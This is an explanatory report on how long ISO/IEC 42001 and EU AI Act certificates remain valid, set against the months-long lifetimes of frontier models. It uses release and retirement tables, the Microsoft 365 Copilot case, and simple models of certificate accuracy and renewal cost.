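# How Long AI Certificates Should Last When Frontier Models Change Within Months

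## What an AI certificate covers and how long it is valid

A certificate is a statement by an assessment body that a named product, process or organisation met stated requirements when the body assessed it. Regulators and buyers have long relied on certificates for lifts, medical devices, factory quality control and information security. Assessment bodies have also issued them for AI since ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work, was published in 2023. Certificates normally last three years under ISO/IEC 42001 and up to four or five under the European Union's AI Act, but newer models often replace the leading ones within months. Whether that mismatch matters depends a good deal on what the assessor examined, which is less obvious than the word "certified" on a product page suggests.

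Certification is a form of conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) gives the EU legal definition of that term as showing whether a product, process, service, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. A certificate therefore shows that a particular subject met a set of requirements on a given date, and it supports no claim about other requirements or later dates.

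LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2025), which the British IT company ANS publishes on its website, lists the standard (ISO/IEC 42001), an approval date of 19 September 2025 and an expiry date of 18 September 2028. LRQA, a certification company, accepts no responsibility for losses from relying on the certificate, except towards people who have a contract with LRQA for that information. ANS's customers can learn from the certificate that an auditor was satisfied in September 2025, but under LRQA's terms, those without such a contract have no claim on LRQA if the auditor was wrong.

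### Organisation, system and model

ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate that large AI suppliers now advertise, covers an organisation's AI management system. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes this as a set of interacting elements through which an organisation sets policies, objectives and processes for the responsible development, provision or use of AI. An auditor looks at who takes decisions, how staff assess risks, how the firm vets its suppliers, and whether the records show people following the procedures. A company could therefore pass whether its model is good or poor.

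A product certificate covers an AI system, meaning a piece of software with an intended use. Bodies that certify products, processes and services follow ISO/IEC 17065, while bodies that audit management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. The association of Europe's national accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for the third-party procedure in Annex VII of the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues report that it does so because the procedure goes beyond an audit of quality management and also covers the system's technical documentation.

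A model is the trained network that many products may share. Few if any frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when they come out) hold a certificate as products, though related assessments are now on the market. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reported that the British Standards Institution (BSI), which both writes standards and certifies, launched three AI assessment schemes in October 2026. One tests applications of large language models, such as chatbots and summarisers, for correct answers, factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. BSI tests the finished application with the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails in place, so the result applies only to that installation and would not carry over to another product on the same model.

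Another BSI scheme can cover a model. BSI assesses how well the developer identifies and controls the model's risks, using two risk management frameworks, one from the US standards institute NIST and one from ISO and IEC. A developer who passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the right to use BSI's Mark of Trust. This is probably the closest thing to a model certificate on sale, though it still covers how the developer handles risks more than how the model behaves. Biometric Update gives no validity period for it.

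Suppliers' announcements blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a model. Microsoft has announced ISO/IEC 42001 certification for "Azure AI Foundry Models", a catalogue of models that its cloud customers can use. The standard applies to management systems, so the certificate covers how Microsoft runs the catalogue. It does not certify any model in it, although a hurried reader will think it does.

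### The three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a certification body, which reviews the application and plans a programme of audits. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, a summary of the general standard for such bodies, the rest of the process covers evidence gathering, findings, the certification decision, surveillance, recertification, special audits, appeals and complaints. The main evidence-gathering audit typically takes one to three weeks, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The certification body issues the certificate once the company has corrected any nonconformities, which are requirements it failed to meet.

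The certificate then lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the two years between full audits. In a surveillance audit, the auditor checks that the management system works in practice, concentrating on the clauses about operation, evaluation and improvement, and samples the controls in the standard's annex. The International Accreditation Service, a US body that accredits certifiers, says in its guide to the general standard (IAS, 2021) that surveillance audits must take place at least once every calendar year except in recertification years, with the first no later than 12 months after the certification decision.

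That rule allows longer gaps than the word "annual" suggests. On the wording alone, a certifier could visit in January of one year and December of the next, almost 23 months apart. European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* considers a milder case, in which a recertification slips from 1 December to 15 January and leaves a calendar year without an audit. In practice, visits mostly come 12 months apart, as the Cloud Security Alliance describes, but anyone relying on surveillance to catch changes in a fast-moving product should know that the gap can be longer.

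A certifier can also act between visits. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems (IEC, 2025). Its final draft has separate clauses on special audits and on suspending, withdrawing or reducing the scope of certification (ISO/IEC, 2025). The three-year term is a maximum, and a certifier who finds a serious problem in month 14 does not need to wait until month 36 to act.

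Nobody seems to have chosen three years with AI in mind. The Cloud Security Alliance traces the period to the general standard and notes that ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, has the same cycle. The general standard dates from 2015, and iTeh Standards lists quality, environmental and workplace-safety programmes among its uses. A paper mill's environmental management system, for example, rarely has to handle a new core technology every few months. Perhaps three years also suits AI governance, which may change more slowly than the models it governs, but the standards contain no argument for it on those grounds.

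A note in the general standard does allow an industry-specific certification scheme to set a cycle other than three years, but an individual certifier cannot do so alone. Some certifiers had been printing one-year certificates inside a three-year cycle, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next audit and partly to reduce the risk that a client would misuse a three-year certificate. In March 2026, European Accreditation (2026) ruled that this practice does not conform, because the expiry date on the certificate has to match the three-year cycle. A certifier that wanted to give an AI developer a 12-month certificate would first need a scheme that specifies that term.

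The issue date on a certificate is also not always the date of the last full assessment. LRQA reissued the ANS certificate, and LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2026) has a new identity number and a "current issue date" of 13 July 2026. The last full assessment was ten months before that date, and the expiry date is still 18 September 2028.

### Four and five years under the AI Act

The AI Act sets its own limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate is valid for the period printed on it, up to five years for AI systems under Annex I and up to four for those under Annex III. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as machinery, toys, medical devices and vehicles. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The issuer is a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to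 carry out third-party assessments.

The notified body may extend the certificate at the request of the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market), but only after a re-assessment. Each extension can last up to five years for product-related systems and four for others. Supplements last as long as the certificate they supplement. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Article 44 gives no reason for the two limits or for the difference between them.

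Jacobs and colleagues explain that in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider checks its own system without a notified body, so there is no certificate to expire. The exception is biometrics, but even there a provider that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications may choose self-assessment (with separate rules for police, immigration and asylum authorities). In practice, the four-year limit therefore applies only to some biometric systems.

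Systems under Annex I go through the assessment already required by the relevant product law, and an AI component counts as high-risk there only if that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Jacobs and colleagues criticize this arrangement because several of the procedures in those laws do not require audits or surveillance of the maker's quality management, including its monitoring of products after sale, whereas both are central to Annex VII of the AI Act. Some products therefore have the longer limit on certificate validity but lighter follow-up. This is hard to justify for software, though a substantial modification triggers a new assessment regardless of the certificate's expiry date.

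Article 44 certificates are for high-risk AI systems. The Act deals with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a separate chapter that does not provide for certificates. If a company builds one of these models into an emotion-recognition system, which falls under the biometrics heading, any certificate covers the system and not the model.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, also postponed the obligations behind these certificates. The date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Biometric Update notes, and the date for Annex I systems is now 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A notified body that issued a full-length certificate for a biometric system on 2 December 2027 would be vouching for it until the end of 2031. Some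 older material still gives the previous deadline. *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI*, from the German testing company DEKRA, urges manufacturers to seek certification before August 2026.

It is hard to say who could issue such a certificate today. On 24 March 2026, BSI announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council, the Raad voor Accreditatie, under a headline presenting it as a step towards assessing high-risk biometric systems (BSI, 2026). DEKRA announced an accreditation from the same council that month. Accreditation attests that a body is competent to do the work, but a body becomes a notified body only when a national authority designates it. BSI's service page accurately describes BSI as "an accredited certification body for biometric AI systems under the EU AI Act", but readers could easily take this to mean that it is a notified body.

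BSI's remaining scheme from October 2026 follows the Annex VII procedure for biometric systems, with a review of the technical documentation, the quality management system and, where applicable, model capabilities and datasets. BSI runs it as a pilot while it works towards designation. Biometric Update reports that until BSI is designated, the service can only help a provider prepare for the formal assessment. DEKRA had not announced a designation either. Another body in the EU may hold one, but two of the most obvious issuers could not yet grant the certificate whose length Article 44 regulates.

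### Microsoft 365 Copilot: one certificate, several models

Many organizations hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and one of the best known certificates has already outlasted a change of models. In March 2025 Microsoft announced that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office apps, had gained the certificate along with Copilot Chat (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). Mastermind, which is accredited by IAS, issued it.

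At that time, Copilot ran mainly on one family of OpenAI models, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, a Polish report of Microsoft's account. A year later, GPT-5 and its successors had become the default, and customers could also choose Anthropic's Claude models. An independent auditor reviewed the management system in March 2026 and, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*, found no nonconformities and suggested no improvements. Microsoft also added a third product, Copilot Studio, to the certificate's scope.

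Copilot's models kept changing after the audit. In July 2026, Microsoft told customers' administrators in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) that models run by OpenAI itself, including GPT-5.6, would become available in Copilot from 9 July. They would be off at first, then switch on automatically on 24 July unless an administrator opted out. On the yearly schedule, the next audit was about eight months away.

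The certificate could remain valid through these changes because it covers Microsoft's risk management rather than a particular model. Bell's announcement describes the certificate as confirming that a third party had validated Microsoft's ability to manage the risks of the "continuous development, deployment, and operation" of Copilot. The auditor therefore looks at how Microsoft handles change. Help Net Security lists supplier management among the areas under evaluation, and Microsoft puts outside model providers through security and privacy reviews before it integrates their models. The March 2026 audit supports the claim that Microsoft had a procedure for adding a new model and followed it.

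The Copilot certificate does not support claims that GPT-5 answers accurately, that Claude resists misuse, or that GPT-5.6, which arrived in Copilot four months later, does either. IAS (2024), which accredits Mastermind, similarly notes in Mastermind's accreditation certificate that accreditation implies no endorsement of the design or performance of the products Mastermind certifies. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* notes that the Copilot certificate does not cover a customer's own content, access permissions or agents. Microsoft tells customers who want certification for their own use of Copilot to engage an assessor themselves.

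Keeping the certificate valid when models change is defensible. If it had lapsed with every new model, Microsoft would have gone through repeated full audits of largely the same procedures, and customers would have learned little from each. This defence is reasonable for buyers who want to know about Microsoft's governance, but much weaker for those who saw "Copilot is certified" and took it as a verdict on the assistant. A perfect score in two consecutive years, across a move from one supplier's models to several, is about equally consistent with excellent governance and an undemanding audit.

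Accounts differ on what kind of audit Copilot underwent in March 2026. Microsoft called it a recertification, and Help Net Security, CentrumXP and Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* followed. Collab365 Spaces calls it a surveillance audit, and the timing strongly favours that reading. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the original certification decision, as this one did, while full recertification, on a three-year cycle, would be due around March 2028. Microsoft also called recertification "the annual proof point", which describes surveillance better than a renewal every three years. The addition of Copilot Studio doesn't show which it was, since a certifier can widen a certificate's scope during a surveillance audit. If this was a surveillance audit, the last full assessment of Copilot's management system dates from early 2025,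 when Copilot ran mainly on one family of models, and the next is due in 2028.

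## How quickly frontier models are replaced and withdrawn

Copilot's auditors examined Microsoft's procedures, so the certificate could stay valid through several changes of model. A certificate that names a model, or a product built on one, depends much more on how long the model lasts. A model is superseded when its developer or a rival releases a more capable one, though the older model usually stays on sale. It is deprecated when the provider announces a withdrawal date, and retired when the provider stops serving it. In recent years the leading model has typically lost its lead within about two months of release. Providers have tended to announce a model's withdrawal after about a year and retire it two to six months later.

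### Release to supersession

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks which model leads with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score on that test, and it estimates all the curves and capabilities together. Results on harder tests reveal more about general capability, and a model needs at least four results to get a score. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. The index measures only capability, so a higher score does not mean that a model is safer or easier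 to certify.

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days, and GPT-5 led for 61 days.

The count probably overstates how often something important changed, because Epoch treats any rise in the best estimate as a change of leader. In October 2025, GPT-5 (150.00) lost the lead to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro (150.48), although the uncertainty range around each score is nine or ten points wide. The same rule can lengthen a lead. GPT-5.5 Pro stayed on top in June 2026 because the newly released Claude Fable 5 scored 0.29 points lower. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.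 Old scores can also shift when Epoch periodically refits the index, and scores can be inflated when developers optimise for particular benchmarks. None of these corrections would bring the seven-week figure close to three years.

Most products do not run on the best model available, so their makers may care more about how soon their model's developer releases the next version. According to Epoch's release dates, Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 after 75 days, and the next four versions followed at intervals of 111, 73, 70 and 42 days. OpenAI took 98 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and another 28 to release GPT-5.2. A newer version is not always more capable, since GPT-5.1 scores 149.84 on the index, slightly below GPT-5.

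### Release to notice, and notice to retirement

Withdrawal dates are easier to establish because providers publish them. The notice and retirement dates in the table come from OpenAI and the older entries in its *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*. Release dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come from Epoch. All the dates are for access through the provider's own API, the interface software developers use. "Planned" marks shutdowns that had not happened by mid-November 2026, and the Gemini date is the one Google listed a month earlier.

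| Model | Released | Notice | Retired | Months to notice | Months of notice | Total months | Provider's current minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Sep 2025 | 26 Mar 2026 | 30.5 | 5.9 | 36.4 | 6 months |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 16.1 | 6.0 | 22.2 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 (planned) | 18.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 | 6 months |
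| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 10.1 | 6.0 | 16.1 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 (planned) | 10.6 | 6.0 | 16.6 | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 22.2 | 60 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 11.8 | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 60 days |
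| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 (planned) | 12.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 60 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | 24 Sep 2024 | Date listed in advance | 24 Sep 2025 | – | – | 12.0 | Date listed in advance |

The median model in the table lasts about 16 months from release to retirement. For the ten models with a dated notice, the median time from release to notice is a little over 11 months.

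Frontier models are superseded early in their time on sale. GPT-5 led the index for 61 days and will have been on sale for 491 when OpenAI switches it off, so a better model will have been available for seven-eighths of that time. This is probably the most important fact about model lifetimes for certification, because customers do most of their work with models that have already lost the lead.

The table is a selection, mostly of flagship models, but a larger count gives nearly the same result. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, recalculated model lifetimes from Siddiqui's earlier census of 22 retirements at three providers. Lifetimes ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, with a median of 16.45, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than 24 months. They rechecked the retirement dates but kept the census's original release dates, which may not be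 the day each model became available on every service.

Both samples leave out models that are still running with no withdrawal notice, which lowers their medians. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was still active in mid-November 2026, 13 months after its release. Small, cheap models can also outlast the flagships released with them. Anthropic kept the March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku in service until April 2026, more than three months after it retired Claude 3 Opus.

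### Promised notice and actual notice

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, and at least three months' for image models and specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company may move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

OpenAI has not always given the six months' notice it promises. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Neither is a preview model or appears to be a specialised variant. OpenAI publishes the three-month schedule and the six-month promise on the same page without explaining the difference. A certifier who based a review period on the promised notice would have had half the expected time.

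Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Claude 3 Opus got about six months, but all five retirement announcements from December 2025 to September 2026 gave 60 to 62 days. A full reassessment of a product on the replacement model would have to fit into those two months, along with the customer's own testing.

Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, normally one year after release. In October 2025, it said it would not retire Claude Opus 4.1 before 5 August 2026 or Sonnet 4.5 before 29 September 2026. It retired Opus 4.1 on the earliest date listed, but kept Sonnet 4.5 available for two more months. For setting a certificate's duration, the earliest retirement date is more useful than the notice period because it is known on the day of release.

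Google has also listed retirement dates for models that are still current. In May 2025, it described Gemini 2.0 Flash as one of its latest stable models and gave its retirement date as 5 February 2026, one year after release. Google can postpone these dates. According to Ku and Siddiqui, its April 2026 release notes gave 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but the lifecycle table later gave 20 October.

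### One model, several retirement dates

Each date in the table applies to one channel. A consumer app, a developer API and a cloud company's marketplace can withdraw the same model at different times, and consumer apps tend to do so first. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that the API would not change for the time being. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI. The last API versions of GPT-4o run until January 2027, eleven months after most ChatGPT users lost the model.

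GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for an even shorter time. OpenAI removed it on 11 March 2026, less than four months after release, but plans to keep it in the API until April 2027.

The gap makes sense given who uses each channel. Someone chatting in an app can switch to the new default the same day, although OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after withdrawing it at the launch of GPT-5, because some paying users said they needed more time. A company that has built software on a model has to evaluate the replacement, test how its application behaves and move its traffic across, and OpenAI cites this work as the reason for its API notice periods. Providers withdraw models because capacity is limited, and Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for new ones.

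Cloud companies that resell models may set their own retirement dates. Anthropic's schedule covers the platforms it operates, including those it runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude follow their own schedules. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on its own platforms on 19 February 2026. Soracom, which offers the model to its customers through Bedrock, gave them an end date of 19 June, four months later. Ku and Siddiqui found that Google Cloud also kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku after Anthropic had retired them.

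A reseller can also withdraw a model before its developer does. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, promises at least 12 months of availability for generally available versions, followed by six more months for existing customers. A third-party tracker, *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, lists dates for GPT-4.1 on Azure that fit this rule, with deprecation on 14 April 2026 and retirement on 14 October 2026. If the tracker is right, Azure's customers lost GPT-4.1 on the day OpenAI first gave notice to its own customers. Smaller hosts may give less warning. DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, although it may adjust this to match the schedules of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

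Even one company's documentation can leave a model's retirement date unclear. In a developer forum thread titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer asked why one Google page announced no shutdown while another gave 20 October 2026. The pages apparently covered different Google services. A certificate meant to end when a model retires would therefore have to name the service as well as the model. After OpenAI shuts down a model, some developers may still be able to use it by arranging dedicated capacity.

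### Model lifetimes against three, four and five years

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 usually last three years. If an assessor had certified a product built on GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released the model, the certificate would run until August 2028, 20 months after OpenAI plans to shut the model down. Because an assessment takes time, a real certificate would start later, and even more of its term would fall after the shutdown.

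The typical lifetime of 16 months is a little under half of a three-year certificate term, a third of a four-year term and just over a quarter of a five-year term. The first version of GPT-4 is the only model in the table that would have lasted longer than a three-year certificate, by 12 days. The longest-lived model in Siddiqui's census lasted a little over 40 months, which is longer than three years but shorter than the four years the AI Act allows for Annex III systems.

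Yearly surveillance audits would catch these changes rather late. If a certificate were issued at release, the developer of the typical model in the table would already have announced its withdrawal by the first audit. By the second, at 24 months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have withdrawn all their models in the table except GPT-4.

The top of the index changes much more often. It had 17 new leaders in the 28 months to June 2026, or about one every 50 days. At that rate, about 22 new leaders would appear during a three-year certificate, 29 during a four-year one and 36 during a five-year one, though nobody knows whether the pace will hold. If a certificate ended whenever a better model appeared, assessors would have about seven weeks for each certificate.

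### The age of evidence and the life of a claim

Published studies of AI also fall behind the models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and recorded the age of the newest model in each study at publication. The median was 281 days, with a range from 11 to 939. Journal articles were much further behind than preprints (papers posted before peer review), with medians of 395 and 56 days. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the model families tested already had a public successor from the same developer. This definition of supersession is narrower than Epoch's, because a rival's better model does not count.

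The typical journal article in the audit appeared 13 months after the release of the newest model it tested, and by that age a typical model in the table already had its withdrawal notice. Only seven of the 40 studies gave a dated snapshot or something equally precise, so for most of them it would be hard to tell exactly which model they tested, let alone whether it was still running.

Iacono acknowledges the audit's weaknesses. He deliberately chose studies that cover a wide range of tasks and publication routes, without a fixed search string or a second person to check the selection and coding. He also refined the coding rules as he went, and produced the paper in two days with heavy use of GPT-5.6. Every study in the sample tested an OpenAI system. The figures therefore describe only these 40 studies and cannot show how common outdated evidence is in AI research generally. Iacono cites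 a much larger, preregistered audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, covering more than 18,000 records, which also found that the tested models were well behind the frontier.

Iacono separates "model age", the time between a model's release and a study's appearance, from "claim currency", how well a conclusion is still supported after the models and the systems around them change. He proposes that claims about rankings, accuracy, or what AI can and cannot do are the most likely to fail when a successor arrives. Even the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 brought reported gains of 5.8 to 15.1 points on four benchmarks. Findings about trust, learning or how a workplace adopts a tool may last longer. Nobody has yet validated this proposal. Iacono did not test whether any study's conclusions had stopped being true, and he gives no expiry period for any kind of claim.

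The same distinction applies fairly well to certificates. A new model release has little effect on a finding about procedures, such as the one behind Copilot's certificate. BSI's test of a chatbot's answers can become outdated much more easily, because the underlying model may be available for only another year. If both results were nine months old when the provider switched models, only the second would need to be reviewed again.

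Replacing a model can change many of a system's decisions. Groq, a company that hosts models, recommended that users of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B move to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. When Ku and Siddiqui compared these two older open models on the same 50 approve-or-decline cases, the replacement reversed 19 decisions (38%), 18 of them from approval to refusal. They made the comparison after the fact, using outputs from an earlier experiment in which the models had different length limits and reasoning settings, so some of the gap may come from the settings. The sample is also small, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 52%. Even a 26% reversal rate would be a serious problem for a certificate that covered how the system decides.

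## Certificates that expire on a fixed date

A certificate with a fixed expiry date ends on that date whether or not what it certifies has changed. Anyone can tell from the date whether it is still valid. The certified company can budget for the next assessment, and the assessor can book staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a fixed schedule leaves less room for argument about whether a review is due, and that repeating assessments in the same pattern lets evaluators compare findings over time.

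A review on a fixed date can also catch changes that nobody reported. The main alternative is a review triggered by an event, such as a large gain in capability, a serious incident or looser limits on what a company's AI agents may do. Charnock and colleagues note that many of these events are visible only inside the developer. An outside evaluator hears of them only if the developer notices them, thinks they matter and reports them. If a supplier weakens a safety filter in March and tells no one, a full assessment in September might still find the change.

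The drawback is that the expiry date doesn't depend on what happens to the system. A three-year certificate for a product built on GPT-5 would look the same after OpenAI had shut the model down. Assessors also end up repeating full assessments of systems that have barely changed. How much this matters depends mostly on how often the subject of the certificate changes.

### How long a certificate stays accurate

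Suppose that material changes (changes large enough that nobody should rely on the earlier assessment without a review) reach a product at an average rate of r a year, at random moments. Suppose also that the first one makes the certificate inaccurate until it expires. The chance that no change has arrived t years after issue is then e^(−rt). Averaging that chance over a validity period of T years gives the share of the period in which the certificate still describes its subject:

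share = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

| Validity period | r = 0.75 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 83% | 63% | 37% |
| 1 year | 70% | 43% | 20% |
| 3 years | 40% | 17% | 7% |
| 4 years | 32% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 5 years | 26% | 10% | 4% |

The outer columns use the dates in the previous section. A product that keeps its model until the provider withdraws it would change models about every 16 months, so r = 0.75. A product that moved to each new version of Claude Opus would have changed every 74 days on average, so r is about 5. The middle value, 2, is illustrative. All three ignore changes to prompts, tools and filters, which would raise the rate, but some new model versions are probably too minor to count.

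Multiplying the share by T gives the average time a certificate is accurate, which can never exceed 1/r, or six months at two changes a year. That average is a little over five months for a one-year certificate and almost exactly six for a three-year or five-year certificate. A certificate is wrong for almost all the time added beyond the first year or so.

Surveillance audits can improve on this. If a yearly visit caught every material change, and the certifier then updated or withdrew the certificate, a three-year certificate would do as well as a one-year one, at 43%. That is the best case, because auditors only take samples and can miss changes.

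If an organisation's procedures change materially once every two years (an illustrative guess), a three-year management-system certificate is accurate 52% of the time without surveillance, and up to 79% with perfect yearly checks. On those numbers, the three-year cycle of ISO/IEC 42001 looks much more reasonable than the AI Act's four or five years would for a product whose model changes twice a year.

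### Do changes arrive at random?

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. Model releases look more regular than that. The five intervals between successive versions of Claude Opus have a mean of 74 days and a standard deviation of about 25 days, whereas random arrivals would tend to give a standard deviation about as large as the mean. Five intervals are weak evidence, but developers plan their releases, so we would expect some regularity.

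When changes come at regular intervals, the date of issue affects how long a certificate stays accurate. If changes came exactly every six months, a one-year certificate issued on the day of a change would be accurate for 50% of its period, compared with 43% under random arrivals. Issued three months later, it would be accurate for only 25%. A three-year certificate would be accurate for 17% of its period if issued on the day of a change and 8% if issued three months later. For long certificates, the accurate share is roughly the average wait for the first change divided by the certificate's length, T, so the pattern of changes affects that share only by changing the average wait.

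A product may change during its assessment, before the certificate is issued. If material changes occur at random, averaging two a year, a system that its developer keeps updating has an 11% chance of a material change during a three-week assessment and a 39% chance during a three-month one. A six-month certificate would be accurate for an average of 63% of its term if the assessment took no time, but only 38% if it took three months. The developer could freeze a version for the assessor, but customers may have moved to another version by the time the certificate comes out.

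Developers also choose when to make changes. A company that knows its assessment is in June may hold back a risky update until July, so the first change comes just after the certificate is issued. The formula would make such a certificate look considerably better than it is.

### The period that costs least

A short period keeps a certificate accurate but means paying for assessments more often. Let c be the cost of one assessment and L the loss from a year in which people rely on a certificate that is no longer accurate. The yearly cost of a period of T years is then

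c/T + L × [1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)]

The first term is the cost of assessments, and the second is the loss during the inaccurate share of the period. When rT is small, the expression in square brackets is close to rT/2, so the total is roughly c/T + LrT/2. Setting its slope to zero gives the cheapest period:

T ≈ √(2c / (rL))

With c = $1 million, L = $10 million and r = 2, the shortcut gives 0.316 years, or 3.8 months. The exact minimum, which satisfies 1 − (1 + rT)e^(−rT) = cr/L, is about 4.9 months. The shortcut is a little rough here because rT is not very small.

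The yearly total is lowest at 4.9 months, at $5.6 million, and rises only to about $5.7 million at either six months or the shortcut's 3.8 months. Any period between four and six months is therefore close to the minimum. The total reaches $6.7 million at one year and $8.7 million, about one and a half times the minimum, at three years.

Of the three inputs, only c has a source. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer might cost around $1 million or more, "with very high uncertainty". The value of r is a rounded middle between two estimates. L is illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on it. If a year of misplaced reliance costs $100 million, the exact cost-minimizing term falls to about 39 days. If it costs $3 million, the term is nearly 14 months. At $2 million, no renewal is worth its price,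 because a fresh assessment provides at most six months of accuracy on average, which is worth only $1 million.

In general, renewal is worthwhile only if c is less than L/r. A faster rate of change can therefore be a reason to shorten the period or, past the point where no renewal schedule is worthwhile, to stop assessing that subject periodically.

The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. The developer usually pays for the assessment, while customers and the public bear much of the loss from an inaccurate certificate. A developer free to set its own period would weigh c against only its own share of L, and would probably choose a longer period than the formula gives. That is a good reason for the scheme or the law to set the period.

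### How long assessments take, and who can do them

Brundage and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from audit organisations, universities and think tanks, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more non-public information and takes less on trust. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

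| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years for the lead auditor | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

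At the first level, an auditor tests one system through its API, reads a limited set of internal documents and mostly accepts what the company says. Brundage and colleagues say that conclusions from such an audit go out of date quickly. At the second level, the auditor reproduces some of the company's own evaluations, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model under test is the one customers get. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively hiding anything.

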